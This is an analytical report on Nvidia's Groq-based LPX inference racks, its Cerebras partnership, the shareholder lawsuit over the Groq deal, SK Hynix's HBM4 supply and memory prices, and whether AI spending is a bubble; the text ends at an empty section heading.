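The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI would be a customer for the Groq-based system. Nvidia's announcement in August named one adopter of the LPX, Nebius, and didn't mention OpenAI. OpenAI could still have ordered the system, since Nvidia called Nebius the first "AI cloud" to adopt it and OpenAI is mainly a model developer. OpenAI could also rent the racks through a cloud company.

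Wheatley described Nebius more broadly, as the first customer to commit to using the product. If that is accurate, OpenAI had not committed by late August. But the description may be a loose paraphrase of Nvidia's wording.

OpenAI's known purchases of fast inference seem to be from Cerebras. Shortly before the August announcement, OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" mode, promising 750 tokens a second, and 财联社 reported that the mode runs on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI could use both suppliers, but its reported order for Nvidia's chip remains unconfirmed.

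### The speed test

The best evidence that the LPU works as designed comes from a test that Artificial Analysis ran in August. The firm ran its standard tests on Gemma 4 31B, with prompts of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, using an LPX system that Nvidia had set up in Nvidia's own data centre. Nvidia published the results, along with those of a separate coding test it ran itself.

| Test | Run by | Median output, tokens a second |
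|---|---|---|
| 100,000-token prompt | Artificial Analysis | 3,431 |
| 10,000-token prompt | Artificial Analysis | 3,382 |
| SPEED-Bench coding questions | Nvidia | 4,767 |

Models divide text into tokens in different ways, which can distort comparisons of speed, so Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An operator can also speed up a model by storing its weights less precisely, but this can make its answers worse. Nvidia said that both companies had checked that the system produced answers of normal quality.

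The speed would make an obvious difference to a programming agent. At the measured rate, the rack could generate 5,000 tokens in about 1.5 seconds. Nvidia says today's most popular agent tools run at around 60 tokens a second. At that rate, the same output would take 83 seconds. The agent would still have to wait for any programs it runs, so the whole job would speed up by less.

Artificial Analysis is independent of Nvidia, but Nvidia chose the model and looked after the machine. The results are good evidence of what the rack can do under favourable conditions, but a customer sharing a busy cloud service may get lower performance.

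Nvidia also claimed in August that the result was four times faster than "the nearest alternative platform", which it did not name in the announcement. That would put the other platform's speed at about 850 tokens a second, presumably on the same model.

### What the test leaves open

Gemma 4 31B is a convenient size for the LPX because one rack can hold the whole model with plenty of room left. A trillion-parameter model would need about eight racks, or GPUs to run part of it.

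Huang's keynote was mainly about splitting every layer of the model between GPUs and LPUs. Nvidia credited the benchmark result to the LPX system and published no measured speed for GPUs and LPUs working together. The connection between the racks could be the slowest part, and testing a model that fits entirely on the LPUs can't show whether it is.

For larger models, Nvidia published a chart of the projected performance of Vera Rubin and the LPX together on "GPT-OSS 2T". This is a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, which Nvidia devised by scaling up GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Nvidia knows its hardware well and may be right, but the projection depends on the company's own assumptions about delays between the racks.

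Nvidia also expects the speed to hold for prompts of several hundred thousand tokens. The two measured results support this, but the longest prompt in the published tests was 100,000 tokens.

The most important gap is that the published results neither support nor contradict the 35-fold claim about throughput per megawatt. Artificial Analysis measured the speed of a single response, but the calculation also requires the number of responses the rack can produce at once and the power it uses. If the rack could serve only one user at 3,431 tokens a second, that would be its total output, but if it could serve 20 at that speed, the total would be almost 69,000. The published results are compatible with either.

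The same goes for cost. An operator deciding whether to offer a $150 tier needs to know the price of the racks and how many paying users they can serve, as well as how fast they run.

### Cerebras, a rival and now a partner

Cerebras is the LPX's most direct competitor. It makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips, and fills much of the wafer with SRAM. The wafer holds far more SRAM than an LPU, and data can cross it without leaving the silicon.

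OpenAI's Ultrafast mode runs at 750 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 on the LPX, but the two speeds can't be compared directly. OpenAI is running a different and probably much larger model, and selling the service to customers. A fair comparison would need the same model and the same number of users on both machines.

Nvidia's rival AMD also plans to pair GPUs with a faster chip for decode. It announced earlier in 2026 that it would combine its racks with Cerebras's processors, according to 财联社. On 1 December, Nvidia announced a similar partnership with Cerebras, planned to last several years.

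The first version uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, to process the prompt. The GPUs then send the KV cache to a Cerebras CS-3 system, which generates the answer. Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two. Cerebras planned to offer the combination in its own cloud before the end of 2026, and the companies said installation in customers' data centres had already begun. They planned to use Vera Rubin and newer Cerebras systems in 2027.

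This division of labour is simpler than the one Huang emphasised in March, because data cross between the machines only once per answer. But it is aimed at the same buyers as the LPX. The companies described the market as "the premium range" of inference, which also includes Huang's $45 and $150 tiers.

Nvidia can profit from Cerebras's success because it sells GPUs whichever machine generates the answer, so the partnership doesn't mean it has given up on the LPX. It is taking the same approach with other companies' chips. 郑 reported that Amazon and the inference start-up d-Matrix are connecting their own processors to Nvidia's systems through NVLink. Still, Nvidia would have had less reason to work with Cerebras if it expected the LPX to take most of this market.

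### Other uses for the racks

According to 郑, Buck said in Washington that the LPX racks could be used for cybersecurity and sandboxing (running untrusted software in isolation). That is odd because the LPU is poorly suited to running ordinary software, which Nvidia designed its Vera CPU racks to do. The report may combine remarks about two products.

A day later, NVIDIA (2026) proposed a more natural second use, in quantum computing. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and an ordinary processor has to use a stream of check measurements to work out which errors have occurred. Engineers call this decoding, which is unrelated to the decode stage of a language model. The processor must keep up with the quantum computer, so short, predictable delays are useful. Nvidia called the LPU "a new approach" to the problem. Huang did not promise this use in March, and it is unlikely to affect sales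 much while quantum computers remain rare.

### The rest of the platform

Vera Rubin is much further along commercially than the LPX. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, about 17 per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the period (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Amazon and Google Cloud were using the hardware by December. These sales are weak evidence of demand for the Groq chip, because customers can buy Vera Rubin without it.

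Production was still below the level Huang had described. In March, he said Nvidia had set up a supply chain that could make "thousands a week of these systems", enough for several gigawatts of data centres a month. In December, Buck put the output of Vera Rubin racks at more than 1,000 a month and rising. He equated 500 racks with about 100 megawatts when discussing a Foxconn factory in Houston, so 1,000 racks would come to roughly 200 megawatts. The difference is large, although the two figures are not directly comparable because Huang was talking about capacity, and perhaps about Blackwell racks as well.

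In July, rumours also spread that Nvidia had postponed Kyber, the rack that joins 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, from 2027 to 2028. The company replied that "our roadmap is intact". Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumour, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

Nvidia's reply is less specific than it sounds. In March, Huang had said Rubin Ultra would also be available in the existing type of 72-GPU rack. Nvidia could therefore release the GPU on time even if Kyber were late, and might consider its roadmap intact. The rumour is unconfirmed, and only deliveries in 2027 can settle it.

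In Washington, Nvidia also announced Kyber Galaxy, a compact version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 that it designed with SpaceX for data centres in orbit. It is due for launch in 2027. Despite the name, it is not the 144-GPU rack, so its launch date is unrelated to the reported delay.

### The lawsuit over the Groq deal

On 2 October, two former Groq engineers, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, sued over the agreement that gave Nvidia the technology. They had left Groq before the deal but still held shares, according to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026). They brought the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in disputes about how companies are run.

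Reports differ on whom Groq's investors sued. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* lists Groq's directors and a former officer as defendants. *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (권, 2026), from the South Korean site inews24, includes Nvidia among the defendants. Law360's list is probably more accurate, since the publication specializes in legal news and the main allegations concern the duties of Groq's board.

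The plaintiffs argue that the board handed over Groq's technology and engineers without holding a shareholder vote or properly trying to get the best price. They accuse directors of serious conflicts of interest, and say that ordinary shareholders lost billions of dollars and were left with little more than a shell, while managers made large gains.

The complaint also helps explain why reports of the deal's value differ. It describes a licence fee of about $17 billion, which matches Nvidia's accounts, and about $3 billion in restricted Nvidia shares for Groq employees who moved to Nvidia. Together they make up the widely quoted $20 billion.

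The plaintiffs object to this structure partly because of tax. In an ordinary takeover, Nvidia would have paid shareholders for their shares. Here it paid Groq for a licence, so the $17 billion counted as taxable income for the company, which left less to distribute to shareholders.

Groq says that the suit has no basis, that it will defend itself vigorously, and that the deal provided considerable value for the company, its investors and its employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) gives some support to the claim about value. It reported just after the deal that shareholders would receive "handsome payouts" even though they were not selling their shares. But the plaintiffs allege that the payouts were too small or unfairly divided, which could be true even if they were large.

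They also say that the price some shareholders received left out the future value of Groq's technology and the benefits of combining it with Nvidia's. Nvidia recorded most of the price as goodwill, which counts against this argument because it shows that Nvidia paid for more than Groq's existing designs. It doesn't settle whether the board could have obtained more, or whether it divided the money fairly.

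*Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq now plans to install Groq 3 LPX racks. Its cloud service would then run on Nvidia's version of the technology Groq invented.

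## What does Nvidia need from SK Hynix?

Nvidia needs SK Hynix mainly for HBM4, the memory beside every Rubin GPU. Samsung and Micron also make HBM4, but Nvidia needed so much in 2026 that it bought from all three companies. The Groq 3 LPU keeps its own data in SRAM, but Nvidia still needs HBM4 because the LPU works beside Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which each contain 576 stacks of it.

### How HBM4 works

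An HBM4 stack contains several DRAM dies, which are thin rectangles cut from a silicon wafer. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect them to a base die at the bottom, which manages the traffic between the DRAM and the GPU.

The stack sits close enough to the GPU to allow a very wide connection. An ordinary memory module sends data over 64 pins at once. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, uses 1,024, and HBM4 uses 2,048. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, according to Siemens (2026). The standard also doubled the number of channels, which a GPU can read independently, from 16 to 32, as Flaherty explains in *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*.

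A stack's bandwidth depends on the width of this interface and the speed of each pin:

gigabytes per second = pins × gigabits per second per pin ÷ 8

At the standard's speed of 8 gigabits a second per pin, 2,048 pins deliver 16,384 gigabits a second. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives 2,048 gigabytes a second, or about 2 terabytes.

A 12-layer stack holds up to 36 gigabytes, according to Samsung (2026), so eight of them make up the 288 gigabytes on a Rubin GPU. At the standard speed, those eight stacks would supply 16.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia originally promised 22, according to a specification table published by Wccftech. To reach that rate, every pin has to run at about 10.7 gigabits a second, a third faster than the standard. The table below repeats the calculation for other speeds. The HBM3 figures come from Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

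| Memory | Pins per stack | Gigabits a second per pin | Terabytes a second per stack | Terabytes a second from eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| HBM4 at the standard speed | 2,048 | 8 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| HBM4 for Rubin, original target | 2,048 | 10.7 | 2.75 | 22 |
| HBM4 at Samsung's advertised speed | 2,048 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 24 |

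Extra layers give a stack more capacity but no more bandwidth, because all the layers share the same 2,048 pins. Nvidia could therefore save DRAM by using shorter stacks without slowing the GPU's access to memory, an option that became attractive later in the year.

### Why was it hard to make?

In early 2026, Nvidia was asking for memory that ran well above the standard speed, and SK Hynix had not publicly shown that it could supply such memory. According to Verdict, SK Hynix advertised HBM4 running at more than 10 gigabits a second per pin. At exactly 10, eight stacks would deliver 20.5 terabytes a second, short of Nvidia's target. SK Hynix may have been testing a faster version, but the advertised figure doesn't show whether it could meet that target.

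Heat was another difficulty. Doubling the number of pins increases power use, and heat from dies in the middle of a stack must escape through other dies. Samsung said its HBM4 was 40 per cent more power-efficient than HBM3E, with 30 per cent better heat dissipation.

Taller stacks are also harder to make, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose each layer has a 99 per cent chance of working after assembly. An eight-layer stack would then work about 92 per cent of the time, and a 12-layer stack about 89 per cent. Real stacks have spare circuits that can make up for some failures, but not all.

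Even a working stack has to pass Nvidia's qualification tests before Nvidia will buy it in volume. SK Hynix said in September 2025 that it had finished developing HBM4 and was ready for mass production. TrendForce's *SK hynix Finalizes World’s First HBM4, Mass Production Ready, Eyes NVIDIA Approval* (2025) indicated in its title that Nvidia, the most important customer, had yet to approve it.

Long before the dinner in February, Huang had asked SK Hynix to supply 12-layer HBM4 six months before its planned launch in early 2026, according to Ahmad (2025), in *SK hynix Maintains Memory Leadership with First HBM4*. In response, the company moved its mass-production target to the second half of 2025. But it was still sending samples to Nvidia in February, and mass-production shipments began only at the end of June, according to a South Korean report relayed by Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly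 starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*. That was more than nine months after the company had said it was ready, so Huang had good reason to mention the tight schedule in his toast.

### From sole supplier to one of three

SK Hynix developed the first HBM in 2013 and began working with Nvidia when Nvidia chose HBM for its AI accelerators, according to SK Hynix (2026). The relationship became much more valuable with the H100, the Hopper GPU that many companies bought during the boom after ChatGPT. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022 and was the only company to supply it for the H100, Herald Business (2026) reports. In 2024, SK Hynix became the first company to mass-produce 12-layer HBM3E.

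Samsung had fallen behind during those years. With HBM4, it tried to catch up by using a newer DRAM process than SK Hynix's and a four-nanometre process for the base die. On 12 February 2026, two days before Huang's dinner, Samsung announced that it had started mass production and shipped the industry's first commercial HBM4. Nation Thailand's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race* (2026) reported that Samsung had brought the shipment forward by about a week and that the memory was understood to have passed Nvidia's quality tests.

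Both South Korean companies have claimed a world first for HBM4, and both claims can be true. SK Hynix (2025) said it was the first to complete development and prepare for mass production, while Samsung said it was the first to ship a commercial product. Samsung's shipment was more immediately useful to Nvidia, which needs finished memory for its GPUs. But the first shipment may have been small, and Samsung did not give a quantity in its announcement.

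After dinner, Huang called Nvidia and SK Hynix "one gigantic team", but he also told the Korea Economic Daily, "Great companies that build great things will inevitably compete well", according to Bloomingbit. He could have meant both. The two companies' engineers have to work closely together to make the memory and the GPU run at full speed. But Nvidia is also SK Hynix's customer, and a customer gets better prices and a safer supply when several companies can make what it needs.

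Huang treated Samsung much the same way at GTC. He visited its booth on 16 March, signed its products and said, "Samsung has many world bests," according to The Asia Business Daily (2026). He also visited SK Hynix's booth with Chey Tae-won and left his signature there.

### Who supplies the memory for Rubin?

In February, TinyFish's *Samsung Ships Industry-First HBM4 Memory for AI* (2026) put SK Hynix's share of Nvidia's HBM4 demand at roughly 70 per cent. TinyFish publishes a news digest and did not say who made the estimate. The figure is for expected demand, and SK Hynix had not yet begun mass-production shipments.

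That month, Micron had to deny rumours that it had lost its place in the HBM4 market, as TrendForce's *Samsung Delivers First-Ever Commercial HBM4* (2026) noted. The denial proved justified on 1 June, when Huang announced in Taipei that Vera Rubin had entered full production and said it used HBM4 from Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung.

If the report about SK Hynix's shipments is right, that announcement came several weeks before the company began delivering mass-produced memory to Nvidia. Nvidia may therefore have relied more on Samsung and Micron for the first Rubin GPUs than the 70 per cent estimate suggests, though SK Hynix could have supplied smaller quantities earlier.

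Herald Business estimated in June that SK Hynix held 50 to 60 per cent of the global HBM market. That figure includes older kinds of HBM and customers other than Nvidia, so it is not necessarily a fall from 70 per cent.

SK Hynix may have lost first place in the wider HBM market by late October. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken it in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. SK Hynix replied on its earnings call that a higher proportion of its HBM4 chips worked than it had planned, and that it was shipping the 12-layer version on schedule. It expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter. These statements don't contradict Bernstein's estimate, which covered only the third quarter.

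Much of Samsung's gain may have come from buyers other than Nvidia. *SK hynix adds second major customer as Nvidia misses Samsung's top five* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first half of 2026. But Samsung also sells phones, televisions and other chips, so Nvidia could have bought a lot of its HBM and still missed the top five. SK Hynix depends more on a few buyers. In the same period it gained a second customer that provided over 10 per cent of its revenue, and the first was presumably Nvidia.

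None of these later figures gives SK Hynix's share of Rubin's memory at the end of 2026. The company was probably still Nvidia's largest HBM supplier, given its early lead and rising output, but the evidence is much weaker than the precise percentages in the press suggest.

### Samsung makes the other chip

Samsung, SK Hynix's main rival, makes the Groq 3 LPU, the chip that best fits Huang's promise. Samsung's foundry, the division that makes chips for other companies, produces it in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. The Asia Business Daily reports that Samsung uses the same four-nanometre process for the LPU and for the base dies of its HBM4. Samsung engineers also helped turn Groq's design into a chip the factory could make, because the start-up had few designers of its own.

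Huang said in his keynote that the chip was already in production and that output was rising as fast as possible. Samsung was more cautious, saying the chip was still in the sampling phase, with initial orders secured and much higher demand expected in 2027. Both statements may be true, since a factory can make finished chips during sampling, but Samsung's account suggests that Nvidia had few chips in March.

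The LPU could slightly reduce Nvidia's need for HBM if customers bought LPX racks in place of some GPUs. But LPUs still need GPUs beside them, and Nvidia sells far more GPUs than LPUs. By December it was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Each rack uses 576 stacks of HBM4, so Nvidia needs over half a million stacks a month. If each stack has 12 layers, that is nearly seven million DRAM dies.

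Samsung wants a larger part in both businesses. When its vice chairman Jun Young-hyun met Huang in Seoul on 8 June, they discussed HBM4E, the improved version of HBM4, and whether Samsung might manufacture the LP40, the LPU planned for 2028. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) describes the LP40 talks as negotiations, so Samsung did not yet have the order.

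### The partnership after the dinner

Chey watched Huang's GTC keynote in March from the VIP section with Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that no chairman of South Korea's four biggest conglomerates had previously attended a technology conference hosted by Nvidia alone. People in the industry thought Chey wanted to strengthen SK Hynix's position after Samsung's early shipment.

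SK Hynix also used the conference to promote custom HBM, in which the base die does some of the processing. One version prepares data before sending them to the GPU, to reduce the GPU's work. SK Hynix says this could raise maximum inference throughput about sevenfold. That is the seller's own figure, but Nvidia is evidently interested in the general idea, since Feynman is reportedly due to use custom HBM.

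On 27 May, SK Hynix's market value passed $1 trillion. Huang and Chey celebrated together at GTC Taipei on 1 June. Huang told South Korean reporters there that performance, quality, reliability and supply all mattered in HBM. "That is why we need to work closely with SK," he said. A day later, he said at another briefing that demand was so explosive that supply "still cannot keep up", according to Herald Business.

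The two men met again in Seoul on 7 June, over dinner with Kwak and other SK executives. Outside the restaurant, Huang said Nvidia was preparing for "a very, very large second half of the year" with SK Hynix. He also said the Vera CPU would use the company's DRAM (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia’s CEO says new Vera chip will use SK Hynix’s memory chips*).

That could be a large order. Instead of HBM, each Vera CPU uses up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM also used in phones, which is slower but cheaper per gigabyte. The 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 can have 54 terabytes in total, more than two and a half times the rack's 20.7 terabytes of HBM4. SK Hynix had already exhibited this memory in March, on removable SOCAMM2 modules fitted to Vera Rubin hardware, so the industry could largely have guessed what Huang publicly confirmed. He did not say how much of it SK Hynix would supply.

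Nvidia and SK Group then announced a wider agreement. It covered memory for Vera Rubin, the Vera CPU, RTX Spark computers and Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. SK Telecom would also build AI data centres in South Korea using Nvidia's designs. Tech Times' *Nvidia and SK Group Sign First Multi-Platform AI Alliance* (2026) says in its subheading that SK Hynix would bring HBM4 to all four products. That is very unlikely for RTX Spark, because its chip is closely related to the GB10 in Nvidia's DGX Spark, which uses LPDDR5X memory.

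The competition continued alongside these agreements. On 18 June, SK Hynix said it had sent 12-layer HBM4E samples to major customers, a month after Samsung announced the same step (박, 2026, *삼성 이어 SK도 HBM4E 샘플 공급…경쟁 더 뜨거워져*).

### Slower memory and shorter stacks

In the autumn, Nvidia lowered its specification for Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 terabytes a second to 19.2. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the new total for a Vera Rubin NVL72 as 1,400 terabytes a second, down from 1,580. Each pin now has to run at about 9.4 gigabits a second, which is still faster than the standard but slower than SK Hynix had advertised a year earlier.

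*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) presented the change as one that Nvidia had to make. A lower target would help with the shortage, because Nvidia could accept working stacks that missed the original speed. Memory problems can't explain the whole revision, though, because Nvidia also cut the speed of the NVLink connections between GPUs, which don't depend on HBM, from 3.6 terabytes a second to 3. *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (ServerNews, 2026) described the new figures as the final specifications, replacing preliminary ones.

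The memory specifications of a smaller Nvidia system, the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8, fell more than those of the larger rack. Its total memory bandwidth fell from 176 terabytes a second to 130, almost exactly what eight memory stacks per GPU would deliver at the standard speed. Its capacity fell from 2.3 terabytes to 2, while the larger rack kept its full 20.7 terabytes. This suggests that Nvidia was saving its best memory for its main product.

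In August, Nvidia also reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to supply a higher proportion of Vera Rubin's HBM4 in shorter, eight-layer stacks. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, manufacturing yields and tight supply.

Shorter stacks are attractive when DRAM is scarce, because 24 dies can make three eight-layer stacks instead of two 12-layer ones. That gives Nvidia enough stacks for 50 per cent more GPUs, and each GPU can keep its full memory bandwidth. But with the same type of die, eight shorter stacks hold 192 gigabytes instead of 288, leaving less room for model weights and KV caches. Customers running very large models would need more GPUs to hold them.

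Denser dies would recover much of the lost capacity. The HBM4 standard allows both 24-gigabit and 32-gigabit dies. An eight-layer stack of 32-gigabit dies holds 32 gigabytes, four fewer than a 12-layer stack of 24-gigabit dies. In October, SK Hynix said customers moving from 12-layer HBM4 to eight-layer HBM4E were reducing the layers to get more stacks from the same total capacity, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. SK Hynix did not name the customers, but the press widely assumed that Nvidia was one.

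Rubin Ultra may change too. Huang presented it in March as a GPU with a terabyte of HBM, but by September Nvidia was reportedly moving away from its earlier 12-layer design (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*). Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly aiming to start volume shipments of eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). If so, Nvidia could not rely on eight-layer HBM4 for large numbers of Vera Rubin racks before then.

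### Who pays for the shortage?

Global DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 per cent on a year earlier, while shipments rose by only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The same amount of memory therefore cost, on average, about four and a half times as much as a year earlier.

Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) that quarter, equal to 80 per cent of its revenue. Few manufacturers ever have an operating margin that high.

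Nvidia also has to pay more. Reports in February put HBM4 at about $700 a stack, or $5,600 for the eight stacks on a Rubin GPU. The research firm TrendForce forecast a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the memory on one GPU would cost $6,900 to $12,700, and the HBM4 in a 72-GPU rack roughly $500,000 to $900,000. Nvidia can pass some of this cost on to customers, but the higher price gives it another reason to want shorter stacks.

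The shortage is hard to fix quickly. Chey said at GTC that wafer supply was more than 20 per cent too low and that adding capacity took at least four or five years. He thought high prices could last until 2030. In October, SK Hynix was still predicting a shortage through 2030, partly because HBM takes more manufacturing resources than simpler memory.

SK Hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. However, its long-term agreements with 14 customers covered only a little over half its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest of the "sold out" figure included orders still under discussion. Customers may also ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of what they request.

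SK Hynix planned to construct new factory buildings early but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand required, so it could still scale back its expansion. That is sensible in an industry with a long history of gluts, and it suggests that the company was less certain about 2030 than its forecast implied.

TrendForce expected the shortage to ease sooner. In November it forecast that general DRAM prices would rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026, then more slowly through 2027, by no more than 5 per cent in each of that year's last two quarters. Prices at the end of 2027 would still be 8 to 31 per cent higher than a year earlier, and TrendForce did not expect them to fall until 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

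Memory makers know their order books better than an outside firm does, but they also benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign five-year contracts. TrendForce has less reason to exaggerate, though its forecasts were changing quickly. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that memory would take 68 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 per cent in 2026. Total spending was due to rise by half, so spending on everything else would have had to fall by about 9 per cent, which is hard to imagine during a building boom. By 25 November, TrendForce had lowered its revenue forecasts for both DRAM and flash memory, the type used in storage drives, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). TrendForce still expected DRAM to remain in short supply throughout 2027, but predicted a surplus of flash.

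Other buyers were in a worse position than Nvidia. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said the leading manufacturers would cut DRAM supply by 30 to 50 per cent over the next two or three quarters. SK Hynix was expanding production at the time, so this probably refers to the supply left for smaller customers, not to total output. SK Hynix had already settled its HBM volumes and prices for 2027, presumably including Nvidia's.

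## Was Huang right that there is no AI bubble?

Huang was right about demand, but his flat denial of a bubble went further than the evidence allows. By early December 2026, Nvidia's sales were twice what they had been a year earlier. The companies using its chips to sell AI had not yet shown that they could earn back what they were spending, and some of their share prices and debts made sense only if revenue kept growing very fast.

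The only reason Huang gave the newspaper in February for denying a bubble was the amount of building still to come, which Bloomingbit put at tens of trillions of dollars. He knows more than almost anyone about orders for AI chips. But he is also their main seller, and customers who fear a bubble may put off buying, so he had good reason to deny one whatever he thought.

### What would count as a bubble?

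In a bubble, people pay far more for an asset than its future income can justify, usually because they expect the price to keep rising or because borrowing is easy. When buyers lose confidence, the price falls and those who borrowed to buy the asset struggle to repay.

By this definition, the size of the project doesn't determine whether there is a bubble. British investors lost heavily on railway shares in the 1840s, although trains still run on many of the lines they paid for. AI could prove just as useful, and investors who overpaid for shares in AI companies could still be ruined.

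Huang's claim therefore combines three questions that can have different answers. Do customers want this much computing? Can the companies that buy it earn back the cost? And do share prices and debts depend on more growth than is likely?

### Is the demand real?

In March, Huang forecast at least $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027. That total is cumulative and probably includes Blackwell systems Nvidia had already delivered. It measures how much Nvidia's customers will spend on equipment, but not how much they will earn from selling AI.

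Nvidia's results since then support the forecast. Revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion. Colette Kress, the finance chief, presented these results as interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned on 12 November and Nvidia did not reinstate him until 11 days later.

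Kress forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, above the $125.1 billion Wall Street expected. She also raised the growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. If she is right, Nvidia will pass Huang's $1 trillion. The last three quarters of the current financial year come to $342 billion, counting the forecast one. Growth of 75 per cent on that base would bring in almost $600 billion the following year. The total would be about $940 billion, without the current year's other quarter or any sales from 2025. Around 7 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from outside data centres, which is too little to change the result. But most of the total is forecast revenue from a financial year that has not started.

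The $130 billion forecast is also a little less impressive than it looks because the quarter has an extra week, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) noted. Revenue would rise 12 per cent from the previous quarter, but average revenue per week only about 4 per cent, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. In the October quarter, revenue grew 20 per cent with no extra week. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since Nvidia had just beaten expectations comfortably and may do so again.

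Other signs point to a shortage of computing power. Memory makers could not meet their orders, which suggests that supply limited Nvidia's sales more than demand did. In his March keynote, Huang said OpenAI was "completely compute constrained", according to Nvidia's transcript. EconoTimes put the backlog of cloud contracts at $2.5 trillion, presumably counting services that customers have ordered but not yet received.

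That backlog consists of promises, though, and a few AI companies made many of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The $2.5 trillion probably includes some of that sum. If so, the backlog depends partly on Anthropic's ability to pay.

Strong sales do not rule out a bubble, because a supplier's results look excellent when its customers are overspending, until those customers cut back. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet, increased its revenue by more than half in the financial year that ended in July 2000. Its shares had peaked that March, and by late 2002 they had lost more than 80 per cent of their value. People wanted the internet, but they were not yet paying enough for it to support everything Cisco's customers had built.

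### What does a buyer need to earn?

Suppose a company borrows money to buy chips and repays it in equal yearly amounts over their useful life. After paying for electricity, buildings and staff, it needs to earn:

yearly amount = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the chips last. At 8 per cent interest, $100 billion of chips must earn $25 billion a year if they last five years. If they are worth running for only three years, the figure rises to $39 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to $19 billion.

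The useful life of a GPU is therefore one of the most important numbers in the argument. A working chip can be uneconomic because newer ones produce many more tokens from the same electricity. Huang said in the keynote that the cloud price of Ampere chips, which Nvidia first shipped about six years earlier, was rising. This is good evidence that old chips can keep earning money when computing is scarce, but it doesn't show what they would earn in a glut, which lenders need to know.

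Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its October quarter. To recover that spending over five years with an 8 per cent annual return, the buyers need to earn about $27 billion a year from those products. Four such quarters of purchases would require $108 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known companies selling AI models, together had revenue at an annual rate of about $118 billion in the autumn, which also had to pay for many other costs.

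The leading AI laboratories do not have to support the whole boom. Kress estimated that they would provide about 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. Many of the other buyers, such as Meta and the big cloud companies, have large profits from other businesses, and they use some of the chips to improve advertising, search and other existing services. They can probably afford their purchases even if the return is poor. However, the cloud companies also rent chips to the laboratories, so the laboratories' finances affect more than 15 per cent of Nvidia's business.

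### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

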